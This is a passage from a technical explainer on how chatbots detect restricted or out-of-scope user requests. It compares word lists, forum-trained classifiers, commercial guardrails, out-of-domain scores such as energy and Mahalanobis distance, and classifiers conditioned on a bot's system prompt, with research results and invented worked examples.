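A classifier can avoid some of these problems by considering all the words in a message together. Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University's socialbot for the 2019 competition, had a module for "red questions", which it was not permitted to answer, such as requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Paranjape, See and colleagues trained the module on posts from one Reddit forum for each subject: r/AskDoctor, r/LegalAdvice and r/financial_advice (*Neural Generation Meets Real People*, 2020).

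The module used multinomial logistic regression on a "bag of words", which means that it counted how often each word appeared and ignored the order. During training, the model learns a weight for every combination of word and class. A positive weight means that the word makes the class more likely, and a negative weight means the opposite. For a new message, the model computes a score for each class:

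score of class = starting value + sum over all words of (count of the word × its weight for the class)

It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class = exp(score of class) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Here exp(score) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power of the score. Suppose the model has four classes, the three restricted subjects and "other", and a user says "can my landlord keep my deposit". The weights below are invented. The scores for "other" are all set to zero as a baseline for the remaining classes.

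| Word | Count | Medical | Legal | Financial | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting value) | | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| can | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| my | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| landlord | 1 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| keep | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| deposit | 1 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **−1.2** | **2.9** | **1.2** | **0** |
| **exp(score)** | | **0.30** | **18.17** | **3.32** | **1.00** |
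| **Probability** | | **1%** | **80%** | **15%** | **4%** |

The legal score, for example, is −1.0 + 0.2 + (2 × 0.3) + 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.9. "Deposit" alone points to finance, but "landlord" outweighs it, and the model correctly chooses law. A word list can't weigh words against each other, because it works like a classifier in which every listed word has a weight so large that one occurrence determines the result.

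The same weights can also produce errors. If "is" and "lovely" have weights of zero, "my landlord is lovely" gets a legal score of −1.0 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 1.3, which gives law a probability of 66%. The user has only mentioned a landlord, but the model can only distinguish a mention from a request for advice by the words themselves. It also ignores word order, so "can my deposit keep my landlord" gets exactly the same score as the real question.

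### Using a word list to label training data

Logistic regression has few weights to learn, so it can be trained on a modest number of examples. A neural network can use word order but needs many more examples, and paying people to label millions of remarks is expensive. Khatri and colleagues labeled them automatically with the same 800-word list that had performed so poorly as a filter.

They ranked more than 5,000 subreddits by the percentage of words in each that were on the list. The paper makes clear that they ranked whole subreddits, not the "forum conversations" mentioned in Amazon's summary for the public. The highest figure was 9.7%. The team treated the 144 subreddits above 1% as offensive and the 2,802 below 0.2% as clean. They assumed that people who swear a lot also make offensive remarks without swearing, so a network trained on comments from both groups could learn from offensive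 remarks that contain no listed words.

But not every comment in an offensive forum is offensive, so the team added a second stage to choose individual comments. They trained another classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for abuse. From the offensive forums, they took 7 million comments to which this classifier gave a probability above 0.8 of being abusive, plus 3 million that contained a listed word. From the clean forums, they took 10 million comments with a probability below 0.3 and no listed words. They then trained the final model, a network that reads each sentence in both directions, on all 20 million comments.

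The results on the Alexa Prize remarks were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Network trained on the Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% |
| Network trained on comments labelled by forum | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Network trained after the second stage | 90.1% | 92.0% |

The word list found only a quarter of the offensive remarks, but it helped to train a model that found nearly all of them. False alarms rose from two or three to well over a hundred. About a quarter of the remarks in the test were offensive, which raised the model's measured precision. On a live bot where only one remark in a hundred was offensive, the same error rates would reduce the final model's precision to about 24%, while the word list's would stay above 70%.

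Amazon kept the list and ran it alongside the model. Hu, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* that by the 2021 competition this combination was too sensitive to listed words and raised too many false alarms. That is surprising, because the list had 99.4% precision three years earlier. Perhaps the list had grown, or live users said the words innocently more often than the people in the test did. The team was replacing the model with a version of RoBERTa, trained partly on offensive remarks from real conversations that an earlier version had missed.

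The model also did not help with most of the restricted subjects. It targeted racism, profanity, hate speech, violence and sexual content, and a question like "Which shares should I buy?" contains none of these. University teams had to detect medicine, law and finance themselves, which is why CASPR had its own list and Chirpy Cardinal had its own classifier.

### Forums as labels for restricted subjects

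In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) used forums to label conversations by subject instead of offensiveness. They collected lists of subreddits about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, and labelled each conversation with its subreddit's subject. They labelled conversations from all other subreddits "safe". The classifier was a neural network with 256 million parameters, already trained on Reddit to fill in missing words.

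The labels were noisy because people in a religious forum also discuss other things and people elsewhere discuss religion. To check the result, the team paid pairs of crowdworkers to chat about an assigned subject and collected 131 conversations containing 1,811 examples.

| Subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Religion | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Drugs | 89.0% | 79.7% |
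| Medical advice | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| Sex and relationships | 77.7% | 32.1% |

The recall figures may slightly understate the classifier's performance. There are about 14 examples per conversation, which suggests that nearly every turn was counted, including turns such as "hi, how are you?" in conversations that only later turned to politics. The precision figures probably overstate its performance, because every conversation in this set was about a restricted subject. The classifier could lose precision only by confusing one restricted subject with another, not by flagging a conversation about an unrestricted subject such as cooking.

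Xu and colleagues attached the topic classifier to BlenderBot, Facebook's open-ended chatbot, and had people chat with it normally. The bot changed the subject in 8.0% of its replies, compared with 2.6% when they used a classifier for offensive language instead. Some people may really have brought up politics or religion, so the 8.0% isn't a false-alarm rate. The bot still changed the subject often enough that people preferred it without the topic classifier.

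The two classifiers detect different things. The offensive-language classifier flagged only 9.6% of the examples from conversations about restricted subjects. An abuse filter therefore misses most discussion of these subjects, even when it detects abuse very well.

Facebook's system checked both the user's message and the bot's own draft, and changed the subject if it flagged either. One test used 180 conversations in which people had deliberately provoked chatbots into saying something unsafe. Human judges accepted 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies with no filter, 73.3% with the topic classifier, 87.2% with the offensive-language classifier and 92.2% with both. The topic classifier helped even though the test was mainly about offensive replies, presumably because people often used politics, religion or sex to provoke the chatbots.

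### Style, context, new subjects and misheard words

A classifier trained on forum posts learns their style as well as their topics. Posts asking for legal advice often run to several paragraphs, with dates and the whole history of the dispute, whereas the Alexa Prize remarks in Amazon's test had a median length of four words. The classifier may therefore miss a short legal question, or wrongly flag a long, aggrieved story about a neighbour because it is written like a legal advice post.

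Xu and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their low recall on the topic of sex and relationships. Their training data came from sexually explicit forums, while the crowdworkers mostly talked about dating. A network that Amazon trained on Wikipedia comments did well on other Wikipedia comments but caught only 41% of the offensive remarks made to socialbots.

Even conversations with another socialbot can be poor training data. Paranjape and colleagues used conversations with the previous year's winning bot to train a classifier that recognises types of user remark, such as complaints and opinions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 on that bot's conversations but only 0.53 on their own. They then labelled 2,407 remarks from their own users by hand and added them to the training data, which raised the score to 0.81. A few thousand labelled remarks from a chatbot's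 own users may be more useful than millions of forum posts.

Both methods also miss context from earlier turns if they process one message at a time. For example, a user who has asked about ibuprofen might follow with "what if I take two", which contains no medical words. CASPR's designers first used a topic classifier of this kind and found that it assigned a new topic to almost every remark in a conversation that stayed on one subject. A classifier that also used the preceding conversation worked much better.

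Context can mislead a classifier. When Paranjape and colleagues tried to detect questions, their model relied too heavily on what the bot had just said. A separate model given only the user's words did better. Context may also help only slightly. When Xu and colleagues tested offensive-language detection, including earlier turns raised the F1 score only from 78.3 to 80.8. Training on conversations in which people had tried to trick the bot made a far larger difference.

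Neither method can recognise a subject that its word list or training data doesn't cover. Khatri and colleagues point out that forums keep up with the news, so a designer could retrain a classifier on recent comments, but they trained their own model on a fixed archive of comments from 2015. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Chirpy Cardinal's team had to write a new module for the subject. CASPR's designers exempted phrases about Covid-19 from their filter and sent them to a dedicated module.

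Retraining on recent posts teaches a classifier new words for the subjects it already covers, but it doesn't add new subjects. Gambling wasn't on Facebook's list, and every unlisted forum counted as safe, so the training data may well have included betting forums as examples of what to allow. If so, the classifier would have been trained to treat betting tips as harmless.

For voice assistants, speech recognition introduces errors before any filtering takes place. Paranjape and colleagues give the example of "Ford v Ferrari", a film title that reached their bot as "four v ferrari". A filter that exempts names from matching would not recognise this as a name. The team also compared how words sound, so that the bot could still match a misheard title to its film. Basu and colleagues noticed that errors became more common as users' remarks got longer, so they may be more likely when someone describes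 a medical or legal problem, which tends to take more words than asking for music.

A correct transcript can also trigger a false match. The Alexa Prize transcripts came in lower case and without punctuation, so "I had lunch with Sue" became "i had lunch with sue", and "sue" would be on any list of legal terms. Amazon later supplied a model that restored punctuation, with an F1 score of about 0.8 for full stops and question marks.

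Designers can also train a model on text containing errors. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues found that Amazon's models for writing replies were very sensitive to misheard words. They retrained the models with simulated mistakes to make them more robust. The same training might help a topic classifier. A word list can't be trained, so its designer would have to guess the likely mishearings and add them one by one.

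### Word filters and denied topics today

Word lists are still sold, nearly unchanged. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers guardrails that developers can attach to a language model, including a word filter. The filter looks for exact matches in both the user's prompt and the model's response, and comes with a ready-made list of profanities, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Developers can add up to 10,000 entries (AWS, *GuardrailWordPolicy*, 2026).

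Microsoft sells a similar filter, which a developer can attach to the input, the output or both. According to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, each entry can be an exact term or a pattern, so one entry can cover "bet", "bets" and "betting" without blocking "better". Microsoft now considers its standard AI classifiers sufficient for most moderation and recommends lists as a supplement, for terms specific to one customer's needs.

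Word lists work well for blocking particular words, such as swear words or the name of a competitor that a company doesn't want its bot to discuss. They are poor at detecting what a user wants, because a person can ask for a share tip without using any word specific to finance.

AWS lets developers restrict subjects with "denied topics". In its example, a banking assistant should avoid illegal investment advice. The developer writes definitions of up to 30 forbidden subjects, and the guardrail evaluates messages in context instead of looking for particular words. This serves the same purpose as Chirpy Cardinal's module, but the developer doesn't have to find a suitable forum and train a classifier on it. It also makes it easier to restrict a subject such as gambling, which the older lists left out.

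The developer still has to know what to forbid. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* warns against using a topic to catch single words or names, and against defining one by its exceptions, as in "all contents except medical information". The bank could therefore make share tips a denied topic, but it could not deny everything except banking, as it would need to do to keep its bot from writing Python scripts.

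## Scores that flag unfamiliar requests

To keep its bot from writing Python scripts, the bank can reuse the examples of allowed requests that its developers collected to train the bot to recognize intents. A detector can score each new message by how much it differs from those examples and flag messages whose scores are too high.

### A test with 150 intents

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a data set that researchers still use to compare such detectors. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, from moving money between accounts to asking whether three-day-old rice is safe, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them. Crowdworkers wrote all the requests. Some of the out-of-domain ones were failed attempts to write a request for one of the 150 intents, and the rest came from prompts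 about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of what the workers wrote for those prompts was out of domain, so someone who knew the 150 intents had to check it. The requests that remained include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", which are typical of what people ask an assistant.

The team compared three schemes. One adds a 151st intent for out-of-domain requests and trains the classifier on examples of it. Another trains the classifier on in-domain requests only, and flags a message if no intent gets a high enough probability. The last first runs a separate classifier that only decides whether a message is in or out of domain. The table shows the results for BERT, a small language model from 2018.

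| Scheme | Out-of-domain training examples | Allowed requests given the right intent | Out-of-domain requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra intent | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra intent | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Probability threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |

BERT was nearly always right about allowed requests but missed around half of the out-of-domain ones. Rasa, a toolkit for building task bots, caught the most out-of-domain requests, reaching 66% with an extra intent and 250 examples, but it got the intent of allowed requests wrong about three times as often as BERT.

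The probability threshold suits a designer who has no out-of-domain examples, but its results were erratic. When the team halved the number of training examples for each intent, BERT's recall rose from 52.3% to 58.9%, while Rasa's fell from 31.2% to 1.0%. The team also used 100 out-of-domain requests to choose the threshold. A designer who has none can instead set it so that, for example, 95% of allowed requests get through. That fixes the rate of false alarms, but the designer still doesn't know how many out-of-domain requests the detector will miss.

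### Highest probability and energy

Like the "bag of words" model in the previous section, an intent classifier gives each intent a raw score, then divides exp(score) by the sum of exp(score) over all intents to get a probability. The simplest test flags a message as unfamiliar if its highest probability is low, because a message that fits no intent should have its probability spread across several. In *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) accept their classifier's choice only if its probability is at least 0.7.

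One method trains the classifier on artificial out-of-domain examples, so the designer doesn't have to collect real ones. It creates some by mixing the embeddings of two requests with different intents in random proportions. A point halfway between "report a lost card" and "transfer money" probably belongs to neither intent. The other examples are ordinary questions from a public question-answering data set. In tests of the method, about 500 examples of each kind worked best.

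The trouble with the highest probability is that the probabilities must add up to 1, so they only compare the intents with each other. A message that fits one intent badly and the rest even worse still gets a high probability for the first. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the raw scores instead:

energy = −log(sum of exp(score) over all intents)

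High raw scores produce low energy, which indicates a familiar message. If every score drops by 4, the probabilities stay the same, but the energy rises by 4.

Suppose the bank's bot has three intents: reporting a lost card, transferring money and opening a share-dealing account. The raw scores below are invented.

| Message | Lost card | Transfer | Share account | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
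| "I've lost my bank card" | 8 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% | −8.00 |
| "I've lost my house keys" | 4 | −1 | −2 | 99.1% | −4.01 |
| "I've lost my card, so move my money to savings" | 7 | 7 | 0 | 50.0% | −7.69 |
| "Which shares should I buy?" | 0 | 1 | 7 | 99.7% | −7.00 |

For the house keys, the sum is exp(4) + exp(−1) + exp(−2) = 54.60 + 0.37 + 0.14 = 55.10. The highest probability is 54.60 ÷ 55.10, or 99.1%, and the energy is −log(55.10), or −4.01.

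With a probability threshold of 0.7, the bot would start cancelling the card of somebody locked out of their house, and it would flag the customer who wants to do two allowed things at once. Qian and colleagues describe the same problem with "I need to talk to a agent about my retirement account", which splits its probability between an intent for agents and one for retirement accounts. Flagging every message with an energy above −6 instead would catch only the message about house keys, and the request for a share tip passes both tests.

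In an image-recognition example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle was almost equally confident about a familiar picture (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, using energy instead of confidence reduced the average share of unfamiliar images missed from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets.

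*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) computed both scores from the same intent classifier and found that energy was better at separating allowed requests from out-of-domain ones. Some out-of-domain requests still passed as allowed unless the classifier was also trained on labelled examples of them.

However, energy can't correct a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. If "lost" is such a strong clue that the request about house keys gets a raw score of 8 for a lost card, both scores will fail to flag it.

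### Distance from known examples

A detector can avoid the classifier's scores and compare embeddings directly. The simplest version uses the distance from the new message to the nearest allowed example:

score = smallest distance between the message and any allowed example

Some versions use the tenth-nearest example, say, so that one mislabelled example can't make a strange message look familiar.

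A different approach is to measure the distance from the centre of a group of examples. The plain distance can mislead, because examples of one intent vary a lot in some dimensions of the embedding and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. In its simpler form, which treats the dimensions separately, it is:

distance = square root of the sum over dimensions of (message − centre)² ÷ variance

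Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and the examples have a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A message 2 units from the centre along the first dimension has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and is quite ordinary. A message 2 units from the centre along the second has a distance of 4 and is very unusual.

According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), early methods of this kind assumed that embeddings form bell-shaped clusters. One cluster per intent is often too few. For example, customers who want to transfer money may be paying rent or moving cash into savings, and they word these requests differently. A single boundary wide enough for both would also include whatever lies between them.

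Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, divide each intent into two clusters. They compute the embeddings with MiniLM, a model of only 22 million parameters that needs no further training. Each cluster gets a radius:

radius = average distance of its examples from the centre + λ × standard deviation of those distances

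For each cluster, the detector divides a new message's Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre by the cluster's radius. If the smallest ratio is above 1, the message lies outside every cluster and the detector flags it. A larger λ widens the boundaries, so the detector flags fewer messages.

To test the method, they hid some of each data set's intents during training, then treated them as out-of-domain. The table gives the F1 score for out-of-domain requests as a percentage, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). DA-ADB is an earlier method that also draws boundaries, but around one centre per intent. Banking77 is a set of customer questions covering 77 banking intents.

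| Data set | Intents known | Highest probability | DA-ADB | Two clusters per intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 59.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 63.9 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Banking77 | 25% | 39.4 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Banking77 | 75% | 46.1 | 69.4 | 86.5 |

In the rows with 25% of intents known, a high F1 score is weak evidence that a detector works well. About three-quarters of the Banking77 messages are then out-of-domain, so flagging every message would give a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 86. DA-ADB barely beats that, and using the highest probability as the score does far worse. With 75% of intents known, flagging every message would give an F1 score of only 40, so DA-ADB's 86.5 is a much stronger result.

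However, with 75% of CLINC150's intents known, the system's F1 score for identifying those intents was 66.3, compared with 88.4 for DA-ADB. Xu, Kang and Lü attribute the lower score to the small models that sort messages after the detector accepts them, and suggest replacing those models with a better classifier. They also used some of the hidden intents to choose λ, so this detector too was tuned on some of what it was meant to reject.

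Distance and probability can also work together. Qian and colleagues multiply the classifier's confidence by a discount that depends on the distance to the nearest example. For distances of 0.5 or more, the formula is:

final confidence = (1 − distance) × classifier's confidence

The discount is smaller below 0.5. Their product flags a message if the final confidence is under 0.2. If the classifier is 99% confident, the product flags the message only when the distance is above about 0.8, and a near request is unlikely to be that far from every example. Across all their test sets, the method caught 79% of out-of-domain requests, compared with 65% for the highest confidence alone. On three sets of messages from real company chatbots, the figures were only 55% and 44%.

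### The likelihood under two language models

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it might seem enough to train one on banking questions and flag whatever it finds improbable. This works badly because the probability of a text also depends on its length and on how rare its words are. Comparing two models removes much of that effect. One is a general language model, and the other is a copy that has had further training on the bot's domain:

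score = log probability under the general model − log probability under the domain model

Log probabilities are negative, and closer to zero for likelier texts. Here is another invented example:

| Message | General model | Domain model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the overdraft limit on my joint account?" | −40 | −25 | −15 |
| "Write me a Python script" | −20 | −22 | 2 |

The Python request has a higher probability than the overdraft question under the domain model alone, mainly because it is shorter. But training on banking made the overdraft question much more probable and the Python request slightly less probable, which is clear from the difference between the models.

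*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) recommends this ratio because a company that has tuned a model for its domain already has both models. It also suggests using the score to choose which model answers, so that unfamiliar questions go to the general one. But a company that restricts a general model with a system prompt has no tuned copy to compare it with, and many companies that rent a model can't see the probabilities it assigns to a user's words.

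### Alquist's unfamiliar requests

Alquist 4.0, a socialbot from the Czech Technical University in Prague, also passed unfamiliar remarks to a more general model. It won the fourth Alexa Prize competition, according to Marek's *Dialogue Management for Conversational AI* (2023). Most of its conversation followed scripts in which designers had written the bot's lines and examples of what users might reply. The scripts worked well when users gave the expected replies, but when they didn't, the bot answered as though they had.

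*Alquist 4.0* (Konrád, Pichl and colleagues, 2021) describes an out-of-domain detector added to the Alquist chatbot. At each point in a script, the bot compared the user's remark with example replies, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Some examples belonged only to that point, and others, such as a request to stop, could apply anywhere. The bot classified the remark as out-of-domain if the similarity was below a threshold. Designers could set one threshold by hand, and the system calculated another from the similarities among each intent's closest examples.

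The chatbot sent out-of-domain remarks to a version of DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations. In one example, the bot asks what the user does in their free time, and the user says they draw pictures, an answer the script doesn't cover. The model asks what kind of pictures, the user says portraits, and the model says that portraits are hard. The script then resumes with a question about visiting galleries. The team trained the model to produce a question or a statement on demand, because the script can resume right after a statement but has to wait for the answer to a question.

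The team checked 4,234 remarks from real conversations by hand. The detector caught 238 of the 273 out-of-domain remarks, a recall of 87%, and raised 15 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. Precision was 99.9% in an earlier test, where 44% of the remarks were out-of-domain, compared with 6% in this one.

Konrád and colleagues preferred misses to false alarms, because a false alarm replaced a line that a person had written for that moment with one from a less reliable model. Larson and colleagues argue that misses are worse in task bots, because a miss produces a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only leads to a message asking the user to try again.

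In Alquist, "out-of-domain" meant only that nobody had written a reply, so it included subjects that are perfectly good for a socialbot, such as drawing pictures. The same detector would be dangerous as a filter for restricted requests. If the user had replied that they trade shares and asked which to buy, the detector would probably have passed the question to the language model, the part of the system the designers controlled least.

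### Signatures inside the model

Shaheen and Mendelson score a text by how unusually its features combine from one layer of a language model to the next. They drop features that are active in nearly every text, keep the ten strongest at each layer, and use the allowed texts to estimate a probability for every pair of features in neighbouring layers:

probability of feature j after feature i = (times i and j occurred together + α) ÷ (all pairs that began with i + α × number of features)

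The small constant α keeps the probability of a pair that never occurred above zero. A new text has 100 pairs between each layer and the next, and its score is the average of −log(probability) over all of them. A common pair with a probability of 0.2 contributes 1.6, while a rare one with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9.

The pairs contain information that the features alone lack. In a preliminary test, checking only whether a text's features had appeared in the allowed texts gave an average AUROC of 0.84, and checking pairs gave 0.92. Checking sequences of three layers gave no further gain. Using the model's raw internal numbers instead of the readable features lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

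Shaheen and Mendelson compared their method with the likelihood ratio. The ratio did better on far requests, with an AUROC above 0.99 in every test, but worse on near requests in the news data, where it scored 0.73 to 0.82 against 0.88 to 0.98 for the feature pairs. The result is useful because near requests are harder to detect and the method leaves the language model unchanged.

The method performed poorly on CLINC150. With the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.87 for the likelihood ratio. Catching 95% of the out-of-domain requests would have meant wrongly flagging 83% of the allowed ones. Each of the 150 intents is narrow, and together they cover so many subjects that almost any pair of features looks fairly normal.

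The larger model did better on CLINC150, scoring 0.84, and Shaheen and Mendelson suggest greater capacity eases the problem. But the larger model did worse than the smaller one on all four news categories, so increasing model size doesn't reliably help. The method is probably best for a bot with one coherent subject, and a poor choice for a general assistant that sets alarms, books flights and converts currencies.

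### Sending uncertain requests to a larger model

A large language model can often use its general knowledge to recognize that a question about a sports team, for example, doesn't match any intent on a list. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested this on CLINC150 in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model, the list of intents without examples, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on the full data, which included some out-of-domain requests.

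| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Allowed requests given the right intent | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Typical time per request | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | nothing extra | $0.25 |

Claude caught far more of the out-of-domain requests than RoBERTa did but also raised more false alarms. The F1 scores imply a precision of about 84% for Claude and 98% for RoBERTa. Claude was also about 400 times slower, and a one-second wait is awkward in a spoken conversation.

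A designer can get some of the benefit at lower cost by sending the large model only the messages that a small classifier is unsure about. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) ran the small classifier up to 20 times on the same message, each time with a random 10% of its internal connections switched off. If the answers varied too much, the message went to the large model. They also trained the small classifier on damaged requests labelled as out-of-domain, such as "looking for a gaming laptop" changed to "looking for a" followed by random letters, to stop it from relying on the words around the subject.

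They used six data sets, three from company chatbots and three from Amazon's shopping services. With Claude 3 Haiku as the large model, the averages were:

| System | F1 score | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 0.658 | 0.03 s |
| Uncertain messages to the large model | 0.697 | 1.29 s |
| All messages to the large model | 0.736 | 2.35 s |

The combination cut the time by 45% and achieved half of the possible gain. Arora and colleagues describe the result as within about 2% of the large model, but that figure leaves out one of the six data sets, whose messages came from a different source than the training data. With it included, the gap is about 4 points. The small classifier did particularly badly on the omitted set, and a designer should expect the same when customers start asking new kinds of question.

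The large models of the time were not good at detecting out-of-domain requests either. The best of the seven models tested caught 64% on average. The models did worse when Arora and colleagues gave them more intents to choose from or made each intent broader. The team therefore tried a two-step method. A model first picks the best intent, without the option of rejecting the message. The system then compares the model's internal representation of the message with those of the intent's examples. On messages to a gaming company, this raised the recall of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 21% to 95%, but the share of allowed requests that it handled correctly fell from 69% to 41%, which would make the method a bad choice for most businesses.

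In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty by how poorly a combination of known examples can reproduce the message's embedding, which requires running the classifier only once. They send uncertain messages to Llama 3.1 8B, which either picks one of the classifier's three best guesses or rejects them all. They taught it to reject by pairing each of a set of in-domain requests with three wrong intents, so they needed no real out-of-domain examples.

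On the three company data sets, the average F1 score was 0.722 when the system sent few messages to Llama, 0.761 when it sent many and 0.757 when it sent all of them. So the classifier was slightly more reliable than Llama on the messages it was surest about, and the designer could let it handle those without lowering the score. Depending on the threshold, between 70% and 98% of the out-of-domain requests reached Llama. Zaera and colleagues don't report how much money or time this saved. The savings would depend mostly on how many allowed requests also go to Llama, since these usually make up most of a bot's traffic.

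Sending messages to a second model helps only if that model is better than the first. With a Llama model that had no extra training on the company's own data, the F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as Llama received more messages.

### Near requests and restricted requests

All these scores measure how much a message resembles the allowed examples, but what a bot may do depends partly on decisions unrelated to resemblance. A bank may let its bot freeze a card but not raise a credit limit, because raising a limit requires a credit check. "Freeze my card" and "raise my card limit" are both short commands about a card. If the designer tightens the threshold until the detector flags the request for a higher limit, it will probably also flag customers who ask to freeze a card in an unusual way.

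Adding intents makes unfamiliar requests harder to flag, because each new intent brings examples that occupy more of the space of possible messages and leave less room between allowed requests and the rest. This may partly explain why the method of Xu, Kang and Lü did worse as the share of known intents rose, although out-of-domain requests also became rarer in those tests.

A better measure of familiarity wouldn't help with restricted requests, because many of them are as familiar as the question about which shares to buy. In the invented example, that question passed the probability and energy tests, and its distance score would place it close to the examples about share accounts. A likelihood ratio would probably accept it too, since training on the bank's conversations makes talk of shares more probable. A system that forwards low-confidence messages wouldn't catch it either, because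 the small classifier's confidence is high.

Training examples taken from real conversations can make the problem worse. Customers will have asked for share tips in those conversations, and unless somebody removes these questions, the detector learns to treat them as normal.

Conversely, many unfamiliar requests are harmless, as Alquist's users showed. In CLINC150, "can you tell me a joke about politicians" is an allowed request, although politics was on Amazon's list of sensitive subjects for socialbots. A detector could not determine from the wording of the request which of the two rules applies.

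The bank can train its classifier to recognise requests for share tips. Its designers can collect examples of these requests, add an intent for them, and write a reply that declines and explains why. The classifier then has to separate "Which shares should I buy?" from "How do I open a share account?" These questions are similar, but it can learn the difference from labelled examples of both. An unfamiliarity score can run alongside the classifier to catch requests about Python scripts or lost house keys.

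## Classifiers that compare a request with the bot's instructions

The bank could train a classifier to recognise requests for share tips, but if it later launched a second chatbot for mortgage customers, its designers would have to collect new examples and train again. A more general detector takes both the bot's instructions (its system prompt) and the user's request as input, and predicts whether the request fits the instructions. If it has been trained on enough different pairs, it can work for a new bot as soon as the designers have written the instructions.

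### Invented bots and invented users

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe a detector of this kind from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They wanted a guardrail that would be ready before a chatbot launched, when there are no real messages to learn from, so they used GPT-4o to generate the training data. It wrote system prompts and, for each one, some requests that fitted and some that were irrelevant to the bot's domain or scope. For variety, the team changed the subject and length of the prompts, added random words as seeds, and asked for difficult cases such as very short or multilingual messages. This produced more than 2 million pairs of prompts and requests, but the experiments used only a small part of them.

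The team trained two small models. In the first, an embedding model with 33 million parameters processes the system prompt and the request separately, and extra trained layers then compare the results and output a probability that the request is off-topic. The second, a version of RoBERTa, reads both texts together as one sequence, so it can relate each word of the request to each word of the instructions. Chua and colleagues recommend the first design for long system prompts and the second for short texts, where it is usually more accurate.

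They compared both with simpler methods on 17,201 invented pairs that the models had not seen:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, texts read together | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained model, texts encoded separately | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of the two embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Joint model before training | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
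| GPT-4o mini, asked to label the request | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |

Plain embedding similarity missed 58% of the off-topic requests, probably because an allowed request needn't resemble the instructions. For example, "What is my balance?" has little in common with three paragraphs about a bank assistant's duties and tone. To let such requests through, a designer has to set a low similarity threshold, which also lets through many off-topic requests. The F1 score of 0.59 also depends on the threshold that the team chose. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is better at 0.89 but still well below that of the trained models.

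GPT-4o mini, with no training for this task, did as well as one of the trained models. GPT-4o did nearly as well by following its instructions, with no separate detector. However, about half the test pairs were off-topic, probably a far larger share than a live bot would receive. At the same error rates, if 50 of 1,000 messages were off-topic, the joint model would catch nearly all of them and raise about 10 false alarms. GPT-4o mini would catch as many but raise about 50 false alarms, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

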